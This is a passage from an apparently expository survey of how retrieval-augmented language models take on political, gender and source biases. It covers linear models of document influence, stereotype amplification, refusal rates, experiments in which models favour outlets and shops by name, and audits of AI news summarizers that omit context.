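A builder's instructions can also keep a model from using anything it learned in training. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) told a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied text, then gave it three true but irrelevant passages. It declined to answer in all 147 runs. When given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, the same model answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly. The test used only 37 distinct questions, all on well-known subjects.

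### When both answers are defensible

In a knowledge conflict, at least one side is wrong. But a model can also favor one kind of answer when several are acceptable. For example, it may usually name a man when asked for a famous singer. A retrieved page about Whitney Houston supports naming a woman instead, without contradicting any fact the model has learned. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) call this a bias conflict in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*.

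The test used 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. For a question about the minimum wage, for example, the answers were better living standards for low-paid workers and job losses in small businesses. Each model answered first without documents and then with one retrieved document per question. Scores ran from −1 (every choice liberal) to 1 (every choice conservative). The retrieved documents themselves leaned liberal, at −0.43.

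| Backbone | Skew without documents | Skew with one document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The four strongly liberal backbones ended up close to the documents' score, while Gemma 2 27B hardly moved. The pass-through defined earlier, which is the slope of a line through these six pairs, is about 0.48, so roughly half of the difference between the backbones remained after retrieval. That figure depends heavily on the two Gemma models, because the other four are so alike.

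A single run per model can't show how strongly the documents influenced it. To measure that, the documents have to change while the model stays the same. Kim and colleagues also asked 145 questions that a man's or a woman's name could answer. On their own, the six backbones favoured men by between 0.51 and 0.67. With a retrieved document the range was almost the same, although the documents favoured men by only 0.25. The documents still influenced the models. When the researchers retrained the search component to favour women to varying degrees, the models' output changed too, and in Llama 3.1 8B it changed by about as much as the documents did.

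### A linear model of the two influences

When the documents vary and the backbone doesn't, the result is close to a straight line:

R = wE + L

Here R is the skew of the application's output and E is the skew of the documents, both on the scale from −1 to 1. The slope w is the model's sensitivity to the documents. At w = 0 the documents have no effect, and at w = 1 a change in E changes R by the same amount. L is the model's own skew without documents. Kim and colleagues introduced the equation for a single document, and *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Yingqi Zhao and three colleagues, extended it to several.

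Suppose a hypothetical policy search tool gives answers with a leaning of R = wE + L, where positive values are conservative. E is the average leaning of the retrieved documents, w = 0.6 is the weight they carry, and L = −0.18 is the underlying model's own leaning. If the tool retrieves equal numbers of liberal (−1) and conservative (+1) documents, then E = 0 and the answers still lean liberal, at R = −0.18. A neutral answer requires E = 0.18/0.6 = 0.30. If a share m of the documents is conservative and the rest are liberal, then E = 2m − 1, so m = 0.65. The tool would need to draw 65% of its documents from the conservative side, and a builder who selected them this way might have to accept less relevant ones.

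Now suppose w is only 0.1. A neutral output would require E = 1.8, but E can't exceed 1. Even if every document is conservative, R = 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08. In general, no mix of documents can produce a neutral output when the model's own skew is larger than its sensitivity. Kim and colleagues found this in Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong political leaning and such low sensitivity that they could not bring it to neutral by changing the documents.

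Most applications supply several documents at once, and their order can matter. The equation then gives each position p its own weight:

R = Σ w_p E_p + L

Suppose the invented tool supplies two documents, with a weight of 0.4 on the first and 0.2 on the second, and L is still −0.18. A conservative document followed by a liberal one gives R = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.02, which is almost neutral. Reversing the order gives R = −0.38.

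To estimate the weights, Zhao and colleagues sorted documents into two opposed groups and set the probability of drawing from each group separately for every position. With two documents, they tried six levels of skew at each position (36 combinations). They tried 64 combinations with three documents and 243 with five. For each combination, they ran the full set of questions, either 200 on politics or 220 asking for a notable person in some occupation, and recorded R. They then fitted an ordinary regression to these results. Its slopes are the weights, and its intercept is L, the predicted output when the documents are balanced.

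They did this in 24 settings, covering four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two topics and three document counts. In each setting, they fitted the equation on four-fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the rest. By their count, the predictions held up in 17 of the 24. The equation fit the political results more consistently, explaining between 90% and 99% of the variation in output skew. On gender, it explained about 99% with two documents, but only 40% for Gemma 2 9B with five.

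On political questions, Llama and Gemma gave the most weight to documents near the top of the list, while Qwen spread its weight more evenly. With five documents on gender, some positions had negative weights, meaning that a document about a woman in one of those positions was associated with slightly more male answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting documents may cause this. The equation can describe this effect but not explain it, because it treats each document's influence as independent.

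### The model's own skew shrinks

L is harder to interpret than the equation suggests. If it were the skew of the bare model, adding liberal documents to a liberal model would make the output more liberal. The table above shows the opposite. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.85 alone but −0.50 with documents that scored −0.43. This gap is too large and too regular to treat as noise, although both papers add an error term to cover such gaps, and Kim and colleagues attribute them to factors such as the quality and relevance of the documents.

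Two published points allow a rough estimate of how much the documents' leaning affects Llama 3.1 8B's political output. The output was at −0.50 when the documents were at −0.43, and it reached zero when they were at about 0.40. A line through those points has a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of about −0.24, so with balanced documents the model would show less than a third of the skew it shows with none. Retrieval seems to replace part of the model's leaning as well as add the documents' own. The prompt may also contribute, because Kim and colleagues included the instruction to answer "based on the CONTEXT" only when they supplied a document.

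A test of the bare model will therefore probably overstate how much political skew reaches a search tool. Measuring the intercept requires testing the running application with its real prompt and a range of documents.

The choice of backbone also affects the product through sensitivity. If two backbones with no leaning of their own, one with a sensitivity of w = 0.6 and the other with w = 0.1, both retrieve from a collection that leans heavily liberal (−0.8), the first produces an output skew of −0.48 and the second −0.08. The first application looks biased and the second looks balanced, but that may only be because the retrieved documents have little effect on the second. A builder also cannot infer a model's sensitivity from the strength of its leaning. Mistral 7B leaned much further left than the Gemma models but was also more sensitive to political documents.

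Model size alone doesn't predict whether a model will follow retrieved documents either. Kim and colleagues found Llama 405B more sensitive to political documents than Llama 8B, and they suggest that larger models are better at following the instruction to use the context. Fouilhé and colleagues gave no such instruction and used false statements, and in their tests larger models tended to rely more on memory.

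### Stereotypes in the documents

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) uses questions to which the right answer is often that nobody can tell. In one, a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting, and the model is asked which of them was the secretary. It can answer the man, the woman or "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that reverse the stereotype, so a model that always answers "unknown" scores zero.

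The researchers built a collection of 64,142 one-sentence documents from nine datasets of paired statements. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it. They ran 16 models without documents, then with the ten closest matches from the stereotyped half, the reversed half or the whole collection. The table shows four of the models' results on unanswerable questions about gender.

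| Backbone | No documents | Stereotyped | Whole collection | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, base | 28.3 | 39.8 | 24.7 | 11.8 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias scores of all 16 models, including the large Qwen model, which had almost no measurable bias on its own. Neither low bias in the underlying model nor o4-mini's training to reason before answering prevented the increase. Reversed documents lowered the scores of 13 models, but o4-mini's score still rose. Stereotyped documents also raised the average score of five models on gender questions, from 9.0 to 31.8 in Chinese and from 1.5 to 11.2 in Japanese.

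Zhang and colleagues describe this as amplification, and the output was more biased with the documents than without them. But it took on only a small part of the documents' skew. If a wholly stereotyped collection counts as E = 1 and a wholly reversed one as E = −1, the gap between the two results for the large Qwen model corresponds to a w of about 0.06. The same calculation gives between 0.02 and 0.14 across the 16 models, far below the 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B on politics. The comparison is loose because the topics and documents differ, but one likely reason for the lower values is that these models could answer "unknown". The documents' polarity also mattered much less when the question included enough information to identify the secretary.

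The share of stereotyped documents that a search component returns doesn't predict the model's bias either. With the whole collection available, the keyword search BM25 retrieved the lowest share of stereotyped sentences, 46%, but GPT-3.5's bias score with it was 17.4. With Contriever, which matches by meaning, the share was 59% and the score was 9.8. Bias rose sharply with the first three documents retrieved, then levelled off or fell after about five, perhaps because the later documents were less relevant.

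Parihar and Cheng (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*. They argue that single sentences are a poor stand-in for what applications retrieve, so they used passages of about 250 words from Wikipedia articles and general web pages. Llama 3 8B filled a blank in a sentence with either a stereotyped or an anti-stereotyped word, and the score measured how much more probable the model rated the stereotyped one. Adding five retrieved passages lowered the average score from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia text and to 2.31 with web text. The score fell for nine of the ten kinds of bias, all except social class.

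The two studies are compatible if the effect depends on what the documents contain. Sentences chosen to express stereotypes about the question's topic push the answer towards those stereotypes, while ordinary prose mostly doesn't, and may draw the model's attention elsewhere. But the reduction did not occur in every model. On the same fill-in test, Mistral 7B's average score rose slightly, from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and to 1.56 with web text.

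Parihar and Cheng then asked the Llama model to reason step by step and cite the passages before choosing. Without retrieval, reasoning barely changed the overall score, from 2.72 to 2.77. With retrieval, it raised the score to 3.41 for Wikipedia and 3.53 for web text, both well above the level without documents. The researchers think that writing out a justification leads the model to rely on stereotyped associations that the varied passages would otherwise have weakened.

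The scoring could also explain this result. It counts a preference for the stereotyped word and treats every preference for the other word as zero. If reasoning strengthened the model's preferences in both directions, the average would rise even though the balance between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices had not changed. Each condition was also run only once, on an older, small model. The result is a good reason to test an application with reasoning on if its users will have it on, but it doesn't establish that reasoning makes retrieval more biased in general.

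### Documents make models less likely to refuse

Some models avoid showing a leaning by declining to answer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on political and gender questions, Llama and Qwen never refused, but the other two models refused most questions until they received a document.

| Backbone and topic | No documents | One document | Five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, politics | 89% | 15.5% | 33.5% |
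| Gemma 2 9B, gender | 96.8% | 14.5% | 53.6% |
| Mistral 7B, politics | 65.5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Mistral 7B, gender | 100% | 0.9% | 5% |

Given a document, a model may treat a request for an opinion more like a question about the text, especially if the prompt asks for the best answer based on the context. Fasolino's model, by contrast, refused because its documents were irrelevant and its instructions forbade it to use anything else. A builder who adds retrieval may therefore see the model refuse fewer sensitive questions but more harmless ones.

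Refusals also distort the measurement of skew because each one counts as zero, so a low skew score means little without the refusal rate. When Gemma was given one document, the liberal share of its answers fell from 95% to 60%, but its political score moved from −0.10 to −0.165, which would suggest that it had become more liberal. Without documents it answered only 22 of the 200 questions, and the score implies that 21 of those answers were liberal. With one document it answered 169, about 101 of them on the liberal side. The model may have refused the more contentious questions when it had no documents, so the two groups of answers aren't strictly comparable.

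### From forced choices to written answers

The tests behind the linear model allow only two answers, so they can't record a response that gives both sides, as a careful writer often would. They also treat an even split as neutral. As Zhao and colleagues point out, that standard makes sense here only because the questions have two equally plausible answers. It wouldn't make sense for a question with a correct answer. An average of zero also doesn't guarantee balance, because an application that always sides with liberals on guns and with conservatives on taxes could score zero while giving everyone one-sided answers.

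The labels are also uncertain. When Kim and colleagues compared judges on a small set of political documents, people agreed with one another about the documents' leaning 64% of the time, and the model that labelled documents for the study agreed with the people 60% of the time.

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, had models write free-form answers to 1,907 questions about news events, each paired with three articles from outlets rated left, centre and right. First, GPT-4o-mini answered each question from one article at a time. The researchers split those answers into single facts and used an automatic pipeline to label about 5,200 as slanted. A fact, even a true one, counted as slanted if only one side's answer included it and including it could sway a reader. Other models then received all three articles and wrote one answer, and the researchers checked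 which facts remained.

On a sample of 500 questions, eight Qwen and Llama models reproduced between 41% and 66% of the slanted facts in each side's articles. Newer models mostly reproduced fewer of these facts than older models of similar size, but they also wrote shorter answers, and slanted facts made up at least as large a share of what they wrote. In both families, a model roughly ten times the size reproduced a larger share of the slanted facts from all three sides. For Llama 3.1, the share from right-leaning articles rose from 46% with 8 billion parameters to 54% with 70 billion.

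Lai and colleagues also conclude that models favour some sides over others, but the evidence for that is weaker. On the full set of questions, four models reproduced slanted facts from the right more often than those from the centre, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but the margin of error for each difference included zero. Several newer models reproduced slanted facts from the centre most often.

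The experiment had no condition without documents, so it can't separate the model's own leaning from the articles' the way the linear model does. Slanted facts made up 8% to 12% of the facts in each of the eight models' answers. Swapping one of these backbones for another would have removed little of the slant, because most of it came from the articles.

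## Does the model favour some sources whatever they say?

Lai and colleagues gave their models one article from each side, with no choice of outlet. A search tool usually retrieves more results than it uses, and the model it is built on often decides which ones reach the user. If that model favours certain publishers or shops, it can select their results even when their content is no better.

Audits of finished products suggest that models favour some sources whatever they say, but can't establish it. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) describes audits in which Microsoft Copilot favoured mainstream news outlets and AI search tools leaned left. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely Fox News or the New York Post. The models may have favoured these outlets because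 of their names or because their articles were more useful.

To test whether a model favours a source for its name or its content, researchers keep the content the same and change only the name attached to it. In a University of Zurich study, described in UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, models judged identical texts differently once they were told who had written them, and marked down texts attributed to a Chinese author.

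### Stated and observed preferences

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on twelve mostly small models from six providers. For news, a model saw two stories about the same event, each labelled with an outlet, and chose the one it judged to have higher journalistic standards. For research, it chose between two paraphrases of one paper, labelled with different journals or conferences. For shopping, it chose between two online shops offering the same product at the same price, with the same description. Khan and colleagues calculated the percentage of comparisons that each source won.

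They also asked the models directly which of two sources was better, with no story or product attached. The table shows how widely the sources' winning percentages were spread, as a standard deviation. Zero means every source won equally often, and a perfectly consistent ranking from best to worst would give about 29.

| Backbone | News, when asked | News, when choosing | Shops, when asked | Shops, when choosing |
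|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

When asked to rank the 70 shops, Ministral was almost perfectly consistent, but a shop's name had practically no effect on which product the model chose. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X when asked, but favoured those with more followers when choosing between stories. A builder therefore can't ask a model which sources it favours and rely on the answer.

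The observed preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were medical and 19% when they were about computer vision. Best Buy won 51% for groceries and 97% for electronics. News outlets' results varied less by topic, perhaps because most outlets cover many topics.

Further training can change these preferences. DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had markedly different preferences from Meta's instruction-tuned version, although both started from the same base model. On political news, the spread was 4.1 for DeepSeek's version and 19.0 for Meta's.

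### Swapping the labels on political news

AllSides, a news aggregator, publishes articles from the left, centre and right about the same event. Khan and colleagues collected such articles for 3,855 events and asked each model to choose one of the three based on journalistic standards. They ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles, so that, for example, a left-leaning outlet's article carried a right-leaning outlet's name. They also varied the order of the articles.

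With the names shown, most of the larger models picked articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets more often than articles from right-leaning ones. This could reflect a preference for left-leaning content or for the outlets' names, and swapping the names helps distinguish the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model picks the left-leaning outlet's article for 50% of events and the right-leaning outlet's for 15%. The experimenters then swap those two names. If the model was responding only to content, it will still pick the left-leaning article 50% of the time, even under the right-leaning outlet's name. If it was responding only to names, it will pick the right-leaning article 50% of the time, because that article now carries the left-leaning outlet's name.

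The actual results were closer to the second pattern. Models still picked right-leaning articles when they were labelled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Content also had some influence, since Khan and colleagues describe the names as adding to a skew against right-leaning articles, not as its only cause. The names affected the smaller models' choices much less, and telling models to disregard their preconceptions about outlets had little effect.

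Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, reached the same conclusion about citations. On news from 2024, language models cited left-leaning outlets more often than conventional search methods did, and controlled experiments traced this to the outlets' identity. The models could identify an outlet's leaning almost perfectly from its name but had difficulty inferring it from an article's text.

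A news tool with this bias could pass over a right-leaning outlet's plain report of a court ruling and still show a conservative column from a centrist paper. Balancing the opinions in the articles would not correct that. But swapping the outlets' names doesn't explain why the names matter. A model that picks CNN over Fox News may be responding to the outlets' politics, their reputations for accuracy, or both, and the swap changes both at once.

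### When sources disagree about a fact

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts to keep the reputations of real outlets from influencing the answers. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building, event or other subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which value was right. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account. They tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders.

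Their measure is the change in the probability of an answer when the sources appear:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources).

For example, a model might give the first table's answer a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 62% when the first table is attributed to a government agency and the second to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the original 50% removes any preference for the answer regardless of source.

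Eleven of the 13 models preferred government and newspaper sources to people and social media accounts, and government ranked above newspapers overall. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most models also gave an answer when they could have chosen "Can't be answered", although nothing in the prompt could settle the dispute.

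Like Khan and colleagues, Schuster and colleagues found that a model's stated preferences about sources do not reliably predict its behaviour. They compared stated and observed preferences in 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the observed one but stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction.

Repetition could reverse the ranking. When the social media account's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, even if both copies came from the same account. The average shift was 30 points with one account and 34 with two different accounts. When a single table named both accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6 points. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of independent sources. A search tool that retrieves several copies of one claim could therefore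 give that claim more weight than a single official statement. The experiment recorded only the probability of each answer letter, so models that reason before answering might behave differently.

### Measuring source preference in live search

In an ordinary search, two sources rarely offer identical content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) still found a way to compare sources fairly. They gave twelve models 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and research papers. Each model wrote a search query, received up to ten results from the live web, and chose which to show the user. It saw only the title, web address and a short extract for each result.

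A separate language model checked every result against each requirement in the request, such as "machine washable" or "under $50", without seeing the addresses or source names. Two results from different sources formed a matched pair only if they met exactly the same requirements. This model agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

Models can also favour results at certain places in a list, so Song and colleagues controlled for position. They showed the model each list repeatedly, moving every item along one place each time, until each had appeared once in every position. They then compared matched items in the same position. If a shirt from Walmart and a shirt from Amazon formed a pair, they checked whether the model selected each shirt when it was third.

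Averaging these results for each source would be misleading, because a shop that mostly competes with Facebook posts would look better than one that mostly competes with Amazon. Song and colleagues instead used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating competitors who have faced different opponents. It gives each source a rating β, with zero for the average source. When an item from a source with rating β meets a matched item from the average source, there are three possible outcomes. The model selects only the first item, selects only the second, or treats both alike, which counts as a tie. The probabilities of these outcomes are in the proportions e^β, 1 and νe^(β/2), where ν controls how common ties are. The preference score τ is the probability of the first outcome minus that of the second:

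τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + νe^(β/2)).

With β = 0.5 and ν = 1, the three proportions are about 1.65, 1 and 1.28. The model selects the first source's item alone 41.9% of the time and the average source's item alone 25.4%, so τ is about 16.5 percentage points. If ties are more common, the same rating has less effect on what users see. With ν = 4, τ falls to about 8 points.

The table gives the scores, in percentage points, for some of the most common sources.

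| Source | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 nano | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +16 | −6 | +6 | +26 | +27 |
| Walmart | +24 | +11 | +11 | +20 | +25 |
| eBay | +23 | −18 | +12 | +1 | −1 |
| Booking.com | +15 | +11 | +6 | +21 | +10 |
| Expedia | −9 | −5 | −6 | −18 | −21 |
| Facebook (places to stay) | −42 | −52 | −43 | −46 | −43 |
| arXiv | +28 | +34 | +29 | +32 | +25 |
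| Medium | −23 | −24 | −26 | −24 | −11 |

Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains. Song and colleagues examined the four most frequent sources in each domain, which gave 144 combinations of model and source. The rating differed significantly from zero in 110 of them, with a median of +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

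The models also largely agreed with one another. Of those twelve sources, only Amazon and eBay were significantly preferred by some models and significantly avoided by another, GPT-5.4 nano. Khan and colleagues also found strong agreement among models with strong preferences, and suggest that overlapping training text from the web may explain it.

This agreement limits what a builder can learn by swapping backbones, as any shared habit does. Replacing GPT-5.4 nano with GPT-5.6 Luna would move eBay's score from −18 to +23, which a builder could easily detect. But Booking.com's score was positive on all twelve models, so swapping one for another would change the strength of that preference without removing it.

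### When the worse item wins

A preference that only breaks ties would do users little harm. To test whether it also affects choices between unequal results, Song and colleagues paired results that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better result met. They then looked at the comparisons in which the model selected just one of the two.

Models chose the worse item in a median of 68% of comparisons, across models and domains, when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from an avoided one. The figure was 19% when both sources were neutral and 2% when the worse item came from the avoided source and the better item from the preferred one. An avoided source's name generally hurt an item's chances more than a preferred source's name helped them. In every domain, most models chose the worse item more often when it came from a neutral source and the better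 item from an avoided one than when the worse item came from a preferred source and the better item from a neutral one.

The 68% figure covers only pairs from opposite ends of the preference scale, and only comparisons in which the model selected exactly one item, so it does not mean that users receive the worse item two-thirds of the time. The kind of page may also explain part of the figure. Among the 20 most frequent sources in the shopping searches, most models avoided five, none of which is mainly a shop: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram. A Reddit post about a shirt may mention every feature the user asked for and still be a poor answer for someone who wants to buy one.

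But the kind of page can't explain all the preferences. Booking.com, Agoda and Travelocity all sell hotel rooms, yet every model scored Booking.com positively and the other two negatively. All twelve models preferred Walmart, while only two preferred Target.

### Hiding and changing the name

Matched items can still differ in ways the requirements don't capture, such as how clearly the extract is written. Song and colleagues therefore tested the effect of the name itself by giving eleven of the models the same lists again in three versions. The first hid the web addresses and masked source names in the text, the second restored only the addresses, and the third was the original.

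Restoring all the source information raised preferred sources' scores by 5.8 points on average and lowered avoided sources' scores by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models, the addresses alone accounted for more than 80% of the increase in the gap between the two groups. The researchers had labelled sources as preferred or avoided using the original lists, so some scores would probably shrink in any repeat of the test because chance had exaggerated them the first time. But the first two versions were both repeats, so this shrinkage can't explain a difference between them, such as the effect of the addresses.

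In a second experiment, Song and colleagues matched items in pairs, one from a preferred source and one from an avoided source, and masked the sources' names in the text. The model had to choose one item from each pair. It saw each pair with the correct web addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders, so every item appeared under each address in each position. If the address had no effect, the model would choose the item with the preferred source's address 50% of the time.

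In shopping, items with a preferred address won by margins ranging from 19 points for GPT-5.4 nano to 65 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The 65-point gap means Maverick chose the item with the preferred address 82% of the time. The gaps were smaller for research papers (9 to 21 points) and places to stay (3 to 24 points). All 36 gaps were positive, but three of those for places to stay were not statistically significant, including Gemini's, which was based on only 15 pairs.

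These experiments show that the displayed source affects the choice. They don't fully separate the effect of a shop's reputation from the effect of the kind of page, because a facebook.com address also suggests that the item is a post. Forcing the model to choose one item probably makes the effect look larger than it would in an ordinary search, where a model can select both.

### Where the preferences may come from

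Khan and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that models favour names that often appear near words of praise, and found that it didn't account for the models' preferences among news outlets. They searched ten large text collections of the kind developers use for pretraining and counted the documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts and ranked high. The measure is crude, since an article accusing an outlet of having no journalistic standards counts the same as one praising it. The collections are also only a stand-in for the models' actual training data, which are not public.

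Song and colleagues propose that a model can learn a source preference from training that rewards good choices. If the better product often comes from one shop, the model may learn to rely on the shop's name as well as the product's description. They tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

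The researchers invented three pairs of shops, including Kelto and Varnis, and attached the names to real product listings. In each of 5,000 training pairs, one product met one more requirement than the other, and the training always rewarded choosing that product. The versions of the training data differed only in how often each name appeared on the better product. Kelto, for example, appeared on it in 80%, 50% or 20% of the pairs. They then tested three small models on new pairs in which both products met the same requirements.

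| Share of training pairs with the target shop on the better product | How often models later chose that shop between equal products |
|---|---|
| No training | about 50% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 20% | 25–29% |

The models learned to prefer or avoid made-up shops, even though the training never rewarded the shop's name itself. The same method strengthened or reversed existing preferences for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress, while balanced pairs brought those preferences close to even.

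The experiment shows that preference training can create a source preference, but not that it created the ones in commercial models. Those could also come from pretraining text, and Khan and colleagues take no position on which stage matters more. Song and colleagues have some indirect evidence for their account. Among each model's 20 most frequent sources, those whose items met more of the users' requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores (correlations of 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for places to stay and 0.68 for research papers). If training data followed a similar pattern, models could have learned their preferences from it.

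### Could the preferences be justified?

The same correlations can be used to defend source preferences. When the model knows little about a particular item, a shop whose items usually meet the request is a better choice. Suppose listings from two shops omit the price, and 70% of the first shop's products fall within the user's budget but only 50% of the second's do. Choosing the first shop every time would serve the user well, even though a matched comparison would show a strong source preference.

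Some models use a source's name to guess at missing information. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the user wanted a shirt for less than $50 and neither listing gave a price. The model chose Walmart over eBay because of "typical Walmart pricing". When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both listings in pairs like this, the preference weakened in all five models they tested but didn't disappear.

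A source's name can also carry information that an extract is unlikely to contain, such as whether a shop accepts returns or a journal has its papers reviewed. In the searches for research papers, all twelve models gave positive scores to the ACL Anthology, which publishes reviewed conference papers, and negative ones to Reddit, as many researchers would. Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good, but add that interest groups can capture them and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the official account.

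Matched comparisons show that Booking.com keeps its advantage over Expedia when the results meet the same stated requirements, but not whether it deserves that advantage. Customers might fare better with Booking.com in ways the requirements don't cover, and finding out would require data on cancellations, complaints and refunds. The case for the favoured source is weaker when a model passes over an item that meets an extra requirement, because the user asked for that feature and the extract shows that the item has it. Even then, the judge sometimes makes mistakes, and the favoured source might make up for the missing feature in some other way.

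Other results are hard to explain by a source's reliability. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name, but in only 53% when the label gave its X handle, @apfactcheck. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. The organization was equally reliable in each case, so these differences came from how the model handled the label. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by publishing under a name that resembles a trusted one.

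## What do summarizers reframe and leave out?

Once an application has its sources, the model condenses them, and at that stage it can mislead a reader without stating anything false. Many people now see these summaries. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that an average of 20% of respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

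### Why accuracy scores miss the problem

An automatic accuracy check usually splits the summary into sentences, looks for support for each one in the source, and reports the share that are supported. Omissions can't lower this score because it covers only what the summary contains.

Journalists at VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. It answered that of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. Both numbers were in its source, but the researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. Only the word "analyzed" is wrong in ChatGPT's sentence, but the sentence suggests a rate of 11%, when the rate among the events investigated was 86%.

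Other standard scores measure how closely a summary resembles its source in wording or meaning. These scores drop only slightly when a summary omits a small part of the source. If 90 customers praise a phone and 10 report that it overheats, a summary that mentions only the praise will still resemble most of the reviews. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, a 2026 paper on summarizing opinions, cites earlier work that found summaries close in meaning to their sources could still suppress minority views.

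### Audits of finished products

The climate example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use material from the journalist's own broadcaster where possible, then rated 2,709 answers.

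The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%). They judged that 14% of answers lacked significant context, meaning facts or viewpoints a non-expert would need. Copilot, for instance, cited an article about a Czech radio debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them. The assistants also added opinions. ChatGPT described President Trump's methods of setting tariffs as "simplistic" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had not used the word. The journalists found significant problems of this kind in 6% of the answers that referred to their own broadcasters' content.

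Significant problems with context appeared in 23% of Copilot's answers, compared with about 10% for each of the other assistants. Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers. A builder can control answer length, so the gap may come from the product's design rather than its model. The study can't show which, because each assistant combines its own model, search system and instructions.

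The raters may also have been strict because they were judging how other companies' products treated their own employers' journalism. The assistants have changed since then, too. The share of answers to the BBC with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in its first round of tests to 37% in this one.

Xia, Batorski and colleagues studied a narrower task in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026). In February and March 2026, they had the built-in summarizers of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet condense the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. On average, the articles supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest could not be verified from the article. In the sample the researchers checked by hand, summaries averaged nearly ten sentences, so a typical summary would contain one or two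 unsupported ones. Most faults were loose wording or added background.

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate the political slant and anger of every article and summary. The summaries were usually at least as neutral as the articles. About 95% of neutral articles got neutral summaries, while 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got summaries with less slant. The results differed a great deal between browsers.

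| Browser | Sentences the article supports | Left-leaning articles made less slanted | Right-leaning articles made less slanted | Angry articles made less angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 34% | 53% | 73% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 21% | 19% | 42% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 30% | 28% | 53% |

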